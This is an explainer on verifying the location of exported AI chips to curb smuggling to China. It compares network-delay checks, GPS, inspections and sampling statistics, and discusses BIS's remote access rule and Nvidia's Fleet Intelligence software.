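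This is less of a weakness for export enforcement than it sounds, because a legitimate owner in Tokyo wants the chip to pass and so has good reason to let it respond quickly. The authorities can set a time limit for each site and treat any slower chip as unconfirmed. A smuggler who adds delay, or routes the traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), only makes the chip look more suspicious. The March text of the Chip Security Act would work well with such a limit, since it requires a report when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion.

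The time limit works only if the server is close enough to the data centre that a circle around the server can include the data centre but exclude every forbidden country. IAPS estimated that the Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few servers each, because they are far from China and Russia. In East Asia and parts of Southeast Asia, each large city or small region might need its own, bringing the total to several dozen at most. AI Frontiers gives a figure of up to 500, but that is for estimating locations accurately anywhere in the world, which is harder than ruling out a few countries.

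Indirect routes make the circles larger. The route data takes between two cities depends on network companies' cables and commercial agreements, which may not offer a direct path. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km instead of 7,500. It also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a chip with that delay could be up to 35,600 km from Seoul. The measurement therefore wouldn't rule out any location, because no two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart.

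Repeated measurements remove some of this error. Congestion can only add time, so the fastest reply is the most informative. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that each server send about 20 challenges in a row and keep the shortest time. Servers can also time signals to one another. Because their positions are known, these times show how delay relates to distance in their region, and the circles can then be drawn tighter than the speed of light alone allows.

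The method the outline favours sets the limit so that about 95% of past measurements fall within it. This gives a tighter and more useful circle than the speed of light does, but it will sometimes be wrong because it is based on past traffic, whereas the physical limit always holds. A regulator could use the tighter circle to decide which chips to investigate and keep the physical limit for stronger claims.

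Using several servers can narrow the area further. If a chip is within 500 km of Singapore and within 200 km of Kuala Lumpur, it must be where the two circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues describe more elaborate calculations. Some use past measurements to find the most probable position, and one tests whether the chip lies inside a triangle of servers around its claimed site. Another still works if an attacker controls some of the servers. The outline recommends repeating any of these checks over hours or days before accusing anyone, because an unusual network route can make a chip in the right place look misplaced.

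The owner does not always have to reveal the chip's position. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that would sit with an AI chip and do the timing itself. The processor could contact the server anonymously, work out roughly where it was, and sign a statement that it was in an allowed area. This would suit an owner willing to prove that a chip was outside China but not to disclose which building it was in. The verifier would have to trust the new processor, which present chips do not have.

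### How accurate is it?

Published estimates of accuracy range from under 10 km to about 100 km, partly because they assume different numbers of servers. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites research that found a median error of less than 100 km. One study reached this accuracy in Europe with 80 landmark servers, and another came close to it in the United States with 450. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median error of about 60 miles (97 km). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, gives about 50 miles (80 km).

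The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University assessed location checks in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites Tech Times. This more recent figure does not contradict the larger ones, since half of all errors are bigger than the median. IAPS mentions an algorithm with a median error below 10 km, but only where there were many well-placed servers.

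Any of these figures is good enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that the method would identify the right country almost perfectly, which is probably true for a data centre far from any border. Near a border, a median error of 60 miles is too large. The check could not reliably tell whether a chip was in Singapore or in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a narrow strait. This would hardly matter for the Chip Security Act, because neither city is in China, but it would matter to an inspector checking whether a chip was still in the building named on its licence.

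A server very close to the chip could check its location much more precisely. But precision of 10 km would require timing the round trip to within a tenth of a millisecond, so small variations in how long the chip took to sign would matter much more. Commerce would also need a trusted server near every site, which may be worthwhile for a few very large data centres but not for every small customer.

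The studies in Europe and the United States covered regions with good networks. O'Gara and colleagues say it is an open question how accurate the method would be in and around countries under export controls, and whether it could serve millions of chips. A trial in Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam would be more informative than another in Europe.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a small team of data-centre security specialists had demonstrated ping-based location on Nvidia's H100 AI chip by 2025. Avellar and Grunewald call this version rudimentary. The demonstration is good evidence that an existing chip can take part in the exchange, but it is little help in estimating how often a large network of servers would raise false alarms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the method's feasibility as high and estimated that putting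 it into practice would take two to four years. In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald thought it would take about a year. Nvidia says it introduced its own location software in 2025.

The method would probably need no new hardware. Nvidia could send existing chips a firmware update, which might cover many of the chips that left the United States before any law took effect. But the owner would have to install it and let the messages through the data centre's firewall. The chip must also be switched on and connected, so the method cannot track a chip in a shipping crate or a warehouse.

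### Why not use GPS or an internet address?

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is far more precise, with errors of about 3 to 100 metres. But the device works out its own position from satellite signals and then reports it, so a regulator has to trust the device, its antenna and everything between them. According to IAPS, researchers built equipment for about $200 that fakes GPS signals. A team at the University of Texas used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course, and the ship's instruments showed nothing wrong. A smuggler would control the building around the chip and could fool a GPS receiver there in the same way.

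GPS signals are also weak, and racks of metal equipment in a data centre can block them. A chip would need an extra receiver and probably an antenna on the roof. Europe's Galileo satellites send signals that a receiver can authenticate, which makes them harder to forge. An attacker might still record real signals and replay them later, so O'Gara and colleagues think the receiver may also need a secure clock nearby. They see satellites as most useful for data centres near the border of a forbidden country, where internet timing is too coarse.

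An internet address is easier to check but weaker evidence. Databases match addresses to places, but an address shows where someone has registered a connection or where the traffic joins the public internet, which may not be where the machine is. A machine in Shenzhen can use an address in Singapore through a VPN. Nearby wifi networks or mobile masts can also be used to locate a device, as phones do, but IAPS cites a demonstration that faked this kind of location with less than $120 of equipment.

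Timing also tends to be more accurate than looking up an IP address, according to *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019). It is much less accurate than GPS, mainly because internet delays correspond only loosely to distance. For anti-smuggling work, being harder to fake matters more than GPS's precision. An IP address can still be useful as a cross-check. If a chip's IP address is in Johor but its replies arrive too slowly to confirm that, an investigator has a reason to look more closely.

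### Checks that people carry out

Avellar and Grunewald compared delay-based verification with five methods that rely more on auditors. They considered three kinds of adversary: groups linked to a state, companies that buy through fronts, and firms set up to broker illegal sales. They rated a method's effectiveness as high if all three would find it difficult to evade, medium if a sophisticated group could evade it, and low if a group with moderate resources could. The ratings are their own judgement, and they did not test the methods.

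CSET asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It accepted only physical inspections and delay-based verification, which it calls ping-based checks. The last column of the table lists its verdicts.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Maturity | Meets CSET's four criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Low | Not invasive | Relatively established | Not assessed |
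| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Established | Yes |
| Inspection by fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up only | Relatively established | No |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established | No |
| Short-notice request to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive | Novel | No |
| Delay-based verification | High | Not invasive | Novel | Yes |

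The high rating for delay-based verification seems generous. IAPS expected determined adversaries to fool it at least some of the time.

In **document tracing**, an auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows their paperwork from the manufacturer to the data centre. The auditor compares the export licence, invoice and purchase order with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's record of what arrived. Software could do much of the reading. But people can fake documents, as they allegedly did with leases in the Super Micro case, and a foreign reseller may refuse to hand over its records. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use tracing mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

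**On-site inspection.** Before a visit, the company sends a floor plan, a list of serial numbers and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then check a random sample of machines against the list. Since the Super Micro indictment, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also confirm the identity of the people they meet, check the stickers for tampering and test whether the machines work.

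An inspector could make a stronger check by switching on some of the chips and requesting a signed attestation, which a dummy server with no chip inside could not produce. The inspector could also use a laptop beside the rack to time the reply, in case a hidden connection was passing the challenge to a real chip in another country. The high rating makes sense for a visit that includes steps like these, but would be hard to defend if the inspector only reads labels.

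Inspectors also need to know which chips should be in the building, and they cannot learn this from BIS's export filings alone. One existing programme, for data centres that BIS has approved in advance, requires inventory logs and a report every six months. Even without such records, an inspector may notice that a building is far too small for the chips its owner has bought.

**Video inspection.** Cameras fixed inside the data centre would let inspectors check the chips remotely. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident cases. For AI chips, each camera could digitally sign its footage and stand in view of another camera, which would record anyone who interfered with it. The main new danger is that someone could replace the live footage with AI-generated video. Adding a laser scanner to detect movement around the racks would mean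 that a forger had to fool both systems.

If fixed cameras are impractical, an auditor can direct a staff member who walks through the building with a camera. The auditor might ask without warning to see a particular rack, or have the staff member hold up a code. These requests help show that the video is live, but a server in the video could still be a dummy. The video also doesn't prove where the building is, because staff can fake the location data attached to a recording. A medium rating seems right for both fixed-camera and walk-through video.

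Under one method, BIS would choose serial numbers at random from a chip register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would examine each chip and send it back. BIS would investigate any chip that didn't arrive.

Choosing chips at random makes these checks effective even with few requests. If a company had diverted 10% of its chips, 30 requests would have about a 96% chance of including at least one diverted chip. If it had diverted only 1%, BIS would need about 300 requests for a similar chance. The same arithmetic applies to samples that inspectors check on site.

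Avellar and Grunewald argue that the disruption would be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare. The agency would need secure storage and trained staff at each office, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

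CSET is less convinced. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote its report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that every method CSET rejected, including mailed-in chips, fell short on security. Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn that an owner might move a serial number to another chip or send in a replica. The owner might also retrieve a single chip before the deadline, since a courier could fly it from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur within a day. Requiring the owner to use an established shipping company would help only if BIS also checked where the parcel was sent from. Retrieving the chips in time would be much harder if BIS asked for dozens at once. CSET's doubts are reasonable for occasional requests, but large random samples with electronic identity checks might deserve the higher rating.

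The two groups agree on how to combine the strongest methods. Delay-based verification would run continuously because it is cheap to repeat and needs nobody on site. Inspectors would visit when a chip stopped responding or responded too slowly. Avellar and Grunewald would also check some of these cases by video before sending anyone. The combined system would let BIS concentrate its few inspectors on the most suspicious sites.

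## Would location checks stop smuggling?

A location check can show that a chip may be missing, but it cannot bring the chip back or stop a smuggler's customer from using it. Avellar and Grunewald stress that their methods detect violations but do not enforce the rules on their own. How much smuggling the checks prevent would depend on which chips they cover and how BIS and the sellers respond when a chip fails a check.

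### What a missing reply means

A fast, valid reply is strong evidence that a chip is near its approved site at that moment. The owner could move the server an hour later, so the check has to be repeated.

A missing reply is much harder to interpret. The chip may be running in Shenzhen with no internet connection, but it may also have broken down, be a spare in a storeroom, or sit behind a recently reconfigured firewall.

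Suppose a company has exported 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 have been smuggled into China and never reply to location checks. If 3% of the other 99,000 are also silent on an ordinary day for innocent reasons, that adds 2,970 silent chips, and about three-quarters of all the silent chips are where they should be. Now suppose BIS waits a month, by which time owners have fixed most faults and only 0.3% of the legitimate chips are still silent. That leaves 297 of them, so about three-quarters of the silent chips are smuggled. The percentages are only illustrative, but they show why a regulator should care more about long silences than short ones. However, waiting gives smugglers another month.

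Ordinary hardware faults are scattered across many owners and dates. If 500 chips from one order stop responding in the same week, theft or a network failure is a much more likely cause, and an honest owner can easily explain a network failure.

When a chip stops responding, the first step should therefore be to ask the owner for an explanation, such as a repair record, and a date when the chip will be back online. If the answer is poor, BIS can send an inspector. Punishing a foreign company is harder. BIS can impose civil penalties by itself, but a criminal case needs an indictment from the Justice Department and usually an extradition, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. BIS also can't collect a fine from a shell company that has already closed.

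Halting further sales is often more practical, because it requires no foreign court. BIS could refuse new licences to the owner and the reseller that supplied it until they account for the missing chips. A halt can hurt honest customers, so BIS should impose one after the owner or reseller fails to explain what happened, not after a single missed reply. But if silence had no consequences, a smuggler could unplug the chips and ignore the emails.

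### Chips that the checks would miss

The largest gap in location checks comes early in a chip's life, because timing checks work only once the chip is connected. Transformer reports that investigations have found smuggling typically happens in transit along established trade routes.

BIS could narrow this gap with a deadline for the first reply. If a chip register showed that a server left for Malaysia in March, and its chips had not replied from the approved site by June, BIS would know to ask about them. Without a register and a deadline, nobody would be expecting a reply, so a chip that never arrived would not count as missing. The deadline would have to allow for honest delays, since a buyer may need to store servers until a building is finished or has electricity.

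Nvidia says the attestation used by its location software works only on its newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News. The earlier demonstration on an H100 suggests that some older chips could take part with different software, but for now BIS would need people to check most of them. A smuggler could therefore avoid electronic checks by buying H100s or H200s, which are still useful for training AI models.

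**Chips kept offline.** Some owners keep computers off the internet for security, which may be reasonable for a bank or a defence ministry. Their chips would need to be inspected. Smugglers could give the same excuse, so BIS would do better to approve offline use before the sale than to accept the explanation afterwards. The final buyer could also keep a chip offline with little hardship, because a location check does not disable a chip that fails it.

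Timing is too imprecise to show which side of a nearby border a chip is on, and slower networks extend this problem to sites much farther from the border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, and timing often narrows a chip's location only to a circle bigger than that. A data centre there would need a landmark server very close by, or regular visits.

A government with enough money and expertise might be able to make a chip in a forbidden country appear to be in a permitted one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tying each chip to a registered site and placing more servers near high-risk countries, which would make this deception harder but not impossible. An ordinary broker is much less likely to manage it, and the known smuggling cases have relied on false papers and relabelled boxes.

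All of these checks also start from a list of declared chips and sites. As a warning, Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relied heavily on inspecting facilities in the late 1980s and partly for that reason failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later began to consider a broad range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities. The equivalent for chips would be to compare location records with trade data, online listings in China and tips from insiders. This could expose a stock of smuggled chips missing from every register.

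### How many chips must an inspector check?

An automatic system can question every connected chip, but inspectors can examine only a sample. If a share *f* of a company's chips is missing, each random check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that *n* checks in a row all do so is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which gives:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

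If 5% of the chips are missing, the chance that 60 random checks will find at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the missing share.

| Share of chips missing | Chance of finding one with 60 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | About 30 |
| 5% | 95% | About 60 |
| 1% | 45% | About 300 |
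| 0.1% | 6% | About 3,000 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre. Sixty checks work about as well for 500,000 chips as for 5,000, which helps an agency with few inspectors.

However, the number of checks BIS needs depends heavily on which group of chips it samples from. Suppose one front company bought 1,000 of a million exported chips and sent them all to China. Only 0.1% of the chips would be missing, so BIS would need about 3,000 random checks across the whole million to be fairly sure of finding a missing one. If it inspected that company, the first check would be enough. BIS should therefore use its suspicions to decide which companies to visit, then choose at random among each company's chips.

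The formula works only if the inspector picks the chips at random. If the company picks them, or can predict which ones the inspector will pick, it can sell the others and pass every time. The formula also assumes that a missing chip is still missing when the inspector looks for it, which is why short notice matters. A company with a month's warning can bring some chips back, or prepare fakes like the dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

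An inspector may also fail to recognise a fake. If he spots only a share *d* of the fakes he checks, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *df*)ⁿ, where *f* is the share of chips missing and *n* is the number of checks. With 5% missing and half the fakes passing, the chance from 60 checks falls from 95% to 78%, and BIS would need about 120 checks to get back to 95%. If every fake passes, no number of checks will help. So it is much better to switch on 60 machines and check signed proof of their identity than to read 1,000 stickers.

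Finding one missing chip is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of how many are missing overall. If 3 of 60 sampled chips are missing, the best estimate of the missing share is 5%, but the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. BIS would want a full inventory before it accused a company of large-scale smuggling.

### When the chip stays put and the user is in China

A chip can pass every location check and still do work that the export controls are meant to prevent. For example, a Malaysian company can keep Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre and rent them over the internet to an AI developer in Beijing. According to CSET, as reported by Voltgrid News, a timing check cannot show who is using a chip.

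For years, a Chinese company could lawfully use the cloud to rent advanced chips that it could not freely buy. It needed a licence to have such chips shipped to its own data centre abroad. BIS restated that requirement in June 2026, but told legitimate data centres that they could keep running the chips they already had, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). By contrast, BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, and it repeated that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, said that China had been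 exploiting such loopholes "for years".

The Commerce Department narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The official text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), attaches the licence requirement to the chips rather than declaring renting to be an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. Those companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will consider applications case by case.

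The rule also applies if a data centre begins to serve such customers after its chips arrive. Its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must then get a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions", which would mainly threaten their supply of new chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or roughly 330 of the newer B200s. That is small compared with the many thousands of chips used to train the most powerful models, but enough for a good deal of research. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule counts the computing power of linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay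 under the threshold by dividing one large customer's work among connected buildings. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

Commerce issued the rule without first inviting public comment, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), but is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Nvidia has urged Congress to write the new controls into law, Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

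To comply, data centres and exporters must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Front companies are a problem here too, because a barred company could rent through a firm in Singapore just as a smuggler could buy through one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing capacity a cloud provider supplies to each customer, which they rate as moderately effective and relatively invasive. They also favour stricter identity checks on chip buyers, but these cannot monitor what happens after the sale.

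Renting is in one respect easier to stop than smuggling, because a cloud provider that discovers a barred customer can close the account the same day, whereas a chip smuggled to Shenzhen probably can't be recovered. Location checks could also help enforce the remote access rule indirectly. A register of chips and sites would show BIS which foreign data centres are big enough to exceed the threshold, and therefore which customer lists to request.

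Under the new rule, BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. The exemption for American-headquartered buyers in the five high-risk countries depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Other buyers there face delays. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had passed proper screening now had to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried about "vilifying an entire region". Chip-level checks might let BIS be more selective, because honest buyers could show that they still have their chips.

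### Would smugglers give up or adapt?

The case for imperfect checks is that smuggling is a business, and checks can make it fail even if smuggling remains possible. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a method is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if some people still evade it. This is especially true for large operations, which have to place many orders. Suppose a front company has a 5% chance of exposure with each order, and exposure ends its supply. It will place an average of 20 orders before being cut off. If checks raise the chance to 30%, the average falls to between three and four.

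The unnamed buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly kept ordering servers for two years. If BIS had noticed after the first few months that many of the chips had never come online, it could have stopped the later sales, even if it never recovered the chips already sold.

Checks would also pressure companies that don't want to smuggle but prefer not to ask awkward questions. Sellers must already follow up warning signs, and a list showing that a customer's last 800 chips have not reported their locations would be very hard to explain away. The seller would have to investigate before shipping the next 800. Rudometkin said his company would adopt Nvidia's location tool if that helped it get approval to sell. If most honest companies did the same, refusing a check would become suspicious.

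The opposing case is that smugglers have adapted to every control so far and can cheaply replace a shell company. A firm that plans to disappear after one shipment loses little when BIS bars it. Smugglers could also switch to chips that the Chip Security Act would not cover, including older ones already abroad, or split their purchases among many small buyers. When Transformer examined the question in 2025, the historian Chris Miller expected demand to continue because Nvidia's Blackwell chips were far better than anything China could make. Buyers may therefore pay smugglers more to take the extra risk.

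The remote access rule could also make smuggled chips more valuable, even as the United States tries to make them harder to get. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and thinks Chinese developers may move their training back to China, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Those developers would then need chips in China. Some would be Chinese-made and some lawfully imported, but others could be smuggled.

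Adapting would take smugglers effort, though. A new front company has to persuade someone to sell to it, and sellers could limit unfamiliar customers to small orders until location checks showed that those chips were in the right place. Dividing 10,000 chips among 100 buyers means 100 sets of papers and many more people who might talk. Checks would therefore probably reduce large, repeated shipments much more than small ones. That would be a substantial gain if big schemes account for most of the trade. They dominate the public allegations, but they are also easier for reporters and prosecutors to find.

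Prices would be an early sign of which side is right. If location checks were working, the price of a new Nvidia server should rise in China relative to Singapore or the United States. If the gap stayed the same after a year of compulsory checks, and China's lawful supply had not grown, smugglers would probably have found a way round the checks.

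## What location checking is already in use?

No US law yet requires location checks on exported AI chips, but two kinds are already in use. US investigators have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, and Nvidia has software that can indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia introduced the software as an option in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would make the software compulsory outside the United States for neoclouds, which are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. More than 100,000 GPUs already use the software, but Nvidia has not explained in its announcements how the software locates them.

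### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that US authorities had placed trackers in shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. According to OODA Loop's *Nvidia*, a short news brief, the trackers were part of the government's investigation into chip smuggling. Nvidia responded, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Nvidia's statement doesn't contradict the report, which was about trackers placed by the government.

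A hidden tracker, unlike a timing check, can work before the servers are switched on, while they are in a lorry or a warehouse. It could also lead investigators to the people who receive the goods. But a smuggler who finds the tracker can throw it away or put it on another lorry. If it is in the packaging, he may remove it simply by repacking the servers, as the logistics firm in the Super Micro case allegedly did. Investigators also have to suspect a shipment before it leaves in order to plant a tracker. Trackers therefore suit criminal investigations better than routine checks on hundreds of thousands of chips.

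### An optional tool for data centres

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could identify which country a chip was in. In a blog post that week, "Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management", Nvidia presented the software as a way for customers to look after their GPUs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate a chip's country but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

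Nvidia also stressed that the software only monitors chips. In August it had said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that Nvidia could not switch off a smuggled chip that appeared in its records, though it could probably use the data to investigate how the chip reached its location.

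The first version was optional, so smugglers had no reason to install it and it could do little against smuggling. It was useful to honest customers because it warned them about overheating, faulty parts and idle machines. Nvidia released the software free to all its data-centre customers in 2026, under the name Fleet Intelligence. Martin dates the blog post about it to May. In that post, the chief scientist of Lambda, a cloud company that had early access, praised the software's alerts and reports on the health of its GPUs but did not mention smuggling.

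### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia explains most of the design in the same post. The system has four main steps:

1. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background, on each server that contains GPUs.
2. The agent collects data on power use, temperature, workload, memory, errors and the connections between chips. It also records which drivers and firmware each machine is running, and sends everything to Nvidia's cloud service.
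3. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent obtains a signed attestation from each supported GPU. Nvidia's attestation service compares this with the values it expects from a genuine chip with unaltered firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.
4. The customer sees the results on a dashboard and can download reports that list its GPUs and whether each one passed.

The agent can read the server's settings but cannot change them. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects, and they can save a sample of the data to their own machine first. This should reassure honest data centres, but a dishonest one could use the code to write an imitation that sends Nvidia invented temperatures and workloads for servers that are no longer there.

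The signed attestation is much harder to fake, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can supply it. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but for those chips Nvidia relies on what the owner's server reports. Those reports are of some use as a record of an honest company's stock, but they are weak evidence against a smuggler.

Nvidia does not explain in its post how the system infers location. The system's dashboard can group servers by "compute zone", which includes servers that the customer enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. If the customer supplies that location, the dashboard shows what the customer claimed rather than a measurement.

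Press reports suggest that Nvidia also estimates a chip's location from communication delays between servers (Szkutak, 2025, *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl*). EconoTimes reports that the system combines these delays with other data from the server (*Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). The Decoder reports that it does not use GPS (*Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*).

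So Fleet Intelligence probably uses delay-based location verification. How well it resists cheating depends on whether the message it times is the one the GPU signs, which Nvidia has not specified in its announcements. If it is, a decoy computer cannot easily respond in the chip's place. If Nvidia times ordinary traffic from the server and collects the attestation separately, a decoy in Singapore could answer the timed messages and later forward the attestation from the chip in China.

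The post doesn't cover where Nvidia's servers are or how often the system gets a chip's country wrong, which an outside researcher would also need to know.

### From an option to a requirement

When MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia in October 2026 whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, the company still did not answer directly. According to Bot Mutiny, it replied that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion" of controlled products, and called it "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing power.

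Nvidia was already changing its private dealings with customers. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) reported on 3 November that Nvidia had told data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The limit applied to who used the chips, not where they were. It was also loose, since a partner with 10,000 H100s could have rented about 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the threshold BIS set later that month. Nvidia now says it is applying the BIS rule worldwide.

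A few days later, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Tom's Hardware, which relayed the report in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, could not immediately reach Nvidia for comment. A company could presumably still buy Nvidia chips without becoming an official partner, so the rule was more an incentive to register than a requirement.

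Nvidia went further in its announcement of 30 November, saying it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States so that they can verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It put this requirement under a heading about technology to combat smuggling and diversion. It also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery and created the post of chief compliance officer.

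Nvidia was under heavy pressure when it announced the measures. Huang had resigned on 12 November amid news reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation for smuggling. The board reinstated him eleven days later. He was due to face questions in Congress the day after the announcement. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg called the new measures a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

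Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators on 3 December that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", a purpose Nvidia had avoided giving the software a year earlier. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that industry and government would have to work together.

### What Nvidia has not said

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that the number is growing. That is a large trial, but it covers fewer GPUs than Megaspeed alone may have imported. As Voltgrid News notes, Nvidia has not published the total number of chips in use, so outsiders cannot tell what share the software covers. Nvidia also has not said how many of the 100,000 are in countries with a high risk of smuggling, or how many are Hopper chips that cannot provide an attestation.

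Voltgrid News also points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, or whether it will apply to chips that neoclouds already own or only to new purchases. If it applies only to new purchases, a company that wants to avoid it has a good reason to buy early.

It also has not said which chip models the requirement covers. If the requirement covers the H100 and H200, Nvidia will need another way to prove those chips' identity, such as its visits to customers' sites.

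There is also no penalty for refusing. Nvidia could stop selling chips to a company that refused, which would hurt a neocloud that wanted to grow but not a front company that needed only one order. Nvidia also sells many chips through server builders and distributors, so it would have to make them enforce the requirement on customers it doesn't deal with directly.

Finally, Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive data outside an audit. Suppose 2,000 GPUs in Malaysia stop sending data on the same day. Nvidia should be able to see this because the data goes to its own cloud service. If it tells BIS that week, an inspector may arrive in time to find evidence, but by the next audit the chips may have been in China for months.

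Neoclouds are a sensible group for the requirement to cover. The front companies in CNAS's more ambitious smuggling scenario would be neoclouds, and Megaspeed is one. But the requirement would not cover a trading firm that claims to be buying servers for its own office. Nvidia could catch some of these buyers by comparing the chips it has sold with the chips that report to Fleet Intelligence, and asking about the rest. It does not mention such a comparison in its announcement.

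### Did Nvidia already think the checks were feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November, that when technical safeguards came up in private, the reaction of Nvidia's staff was "yeah, of course we can do this".

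Foster's account is plausible but weak evidence. He said that Nvidia "never put anything in writing", and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. He also has an interest in showing that his bill is practical. It is also unclear how much Nvidia was agreeing to, because instead of a signal from the chip, the Act could accept written confirmation or an audit, which almost any company could manage.

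Others have since stated the claim more strongly than Foster's account supports. Newsroom America's *Nvidia CEO Acknowledges Chip Smuggling to China as Lawmakers Press for Probe* (2026) reports that by early December MIT Technology Review was saying its own story had revealed that Nvidia privately confirmed it could track its chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says simply that Nvidia agrees it can provide location verification through software.

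Nvidia's own actions are better evidence. It made a location tool compulsory for foreign customers and promoted it to the Senate, which it would be unlikely to do if it doubted that it could locate its chips. "Potentially infeasible" is therefore hard to defend for Nvidia's newest chips. But the association represents many other companies, some of which may lack an attestation service or the staff to run a worldwide system.

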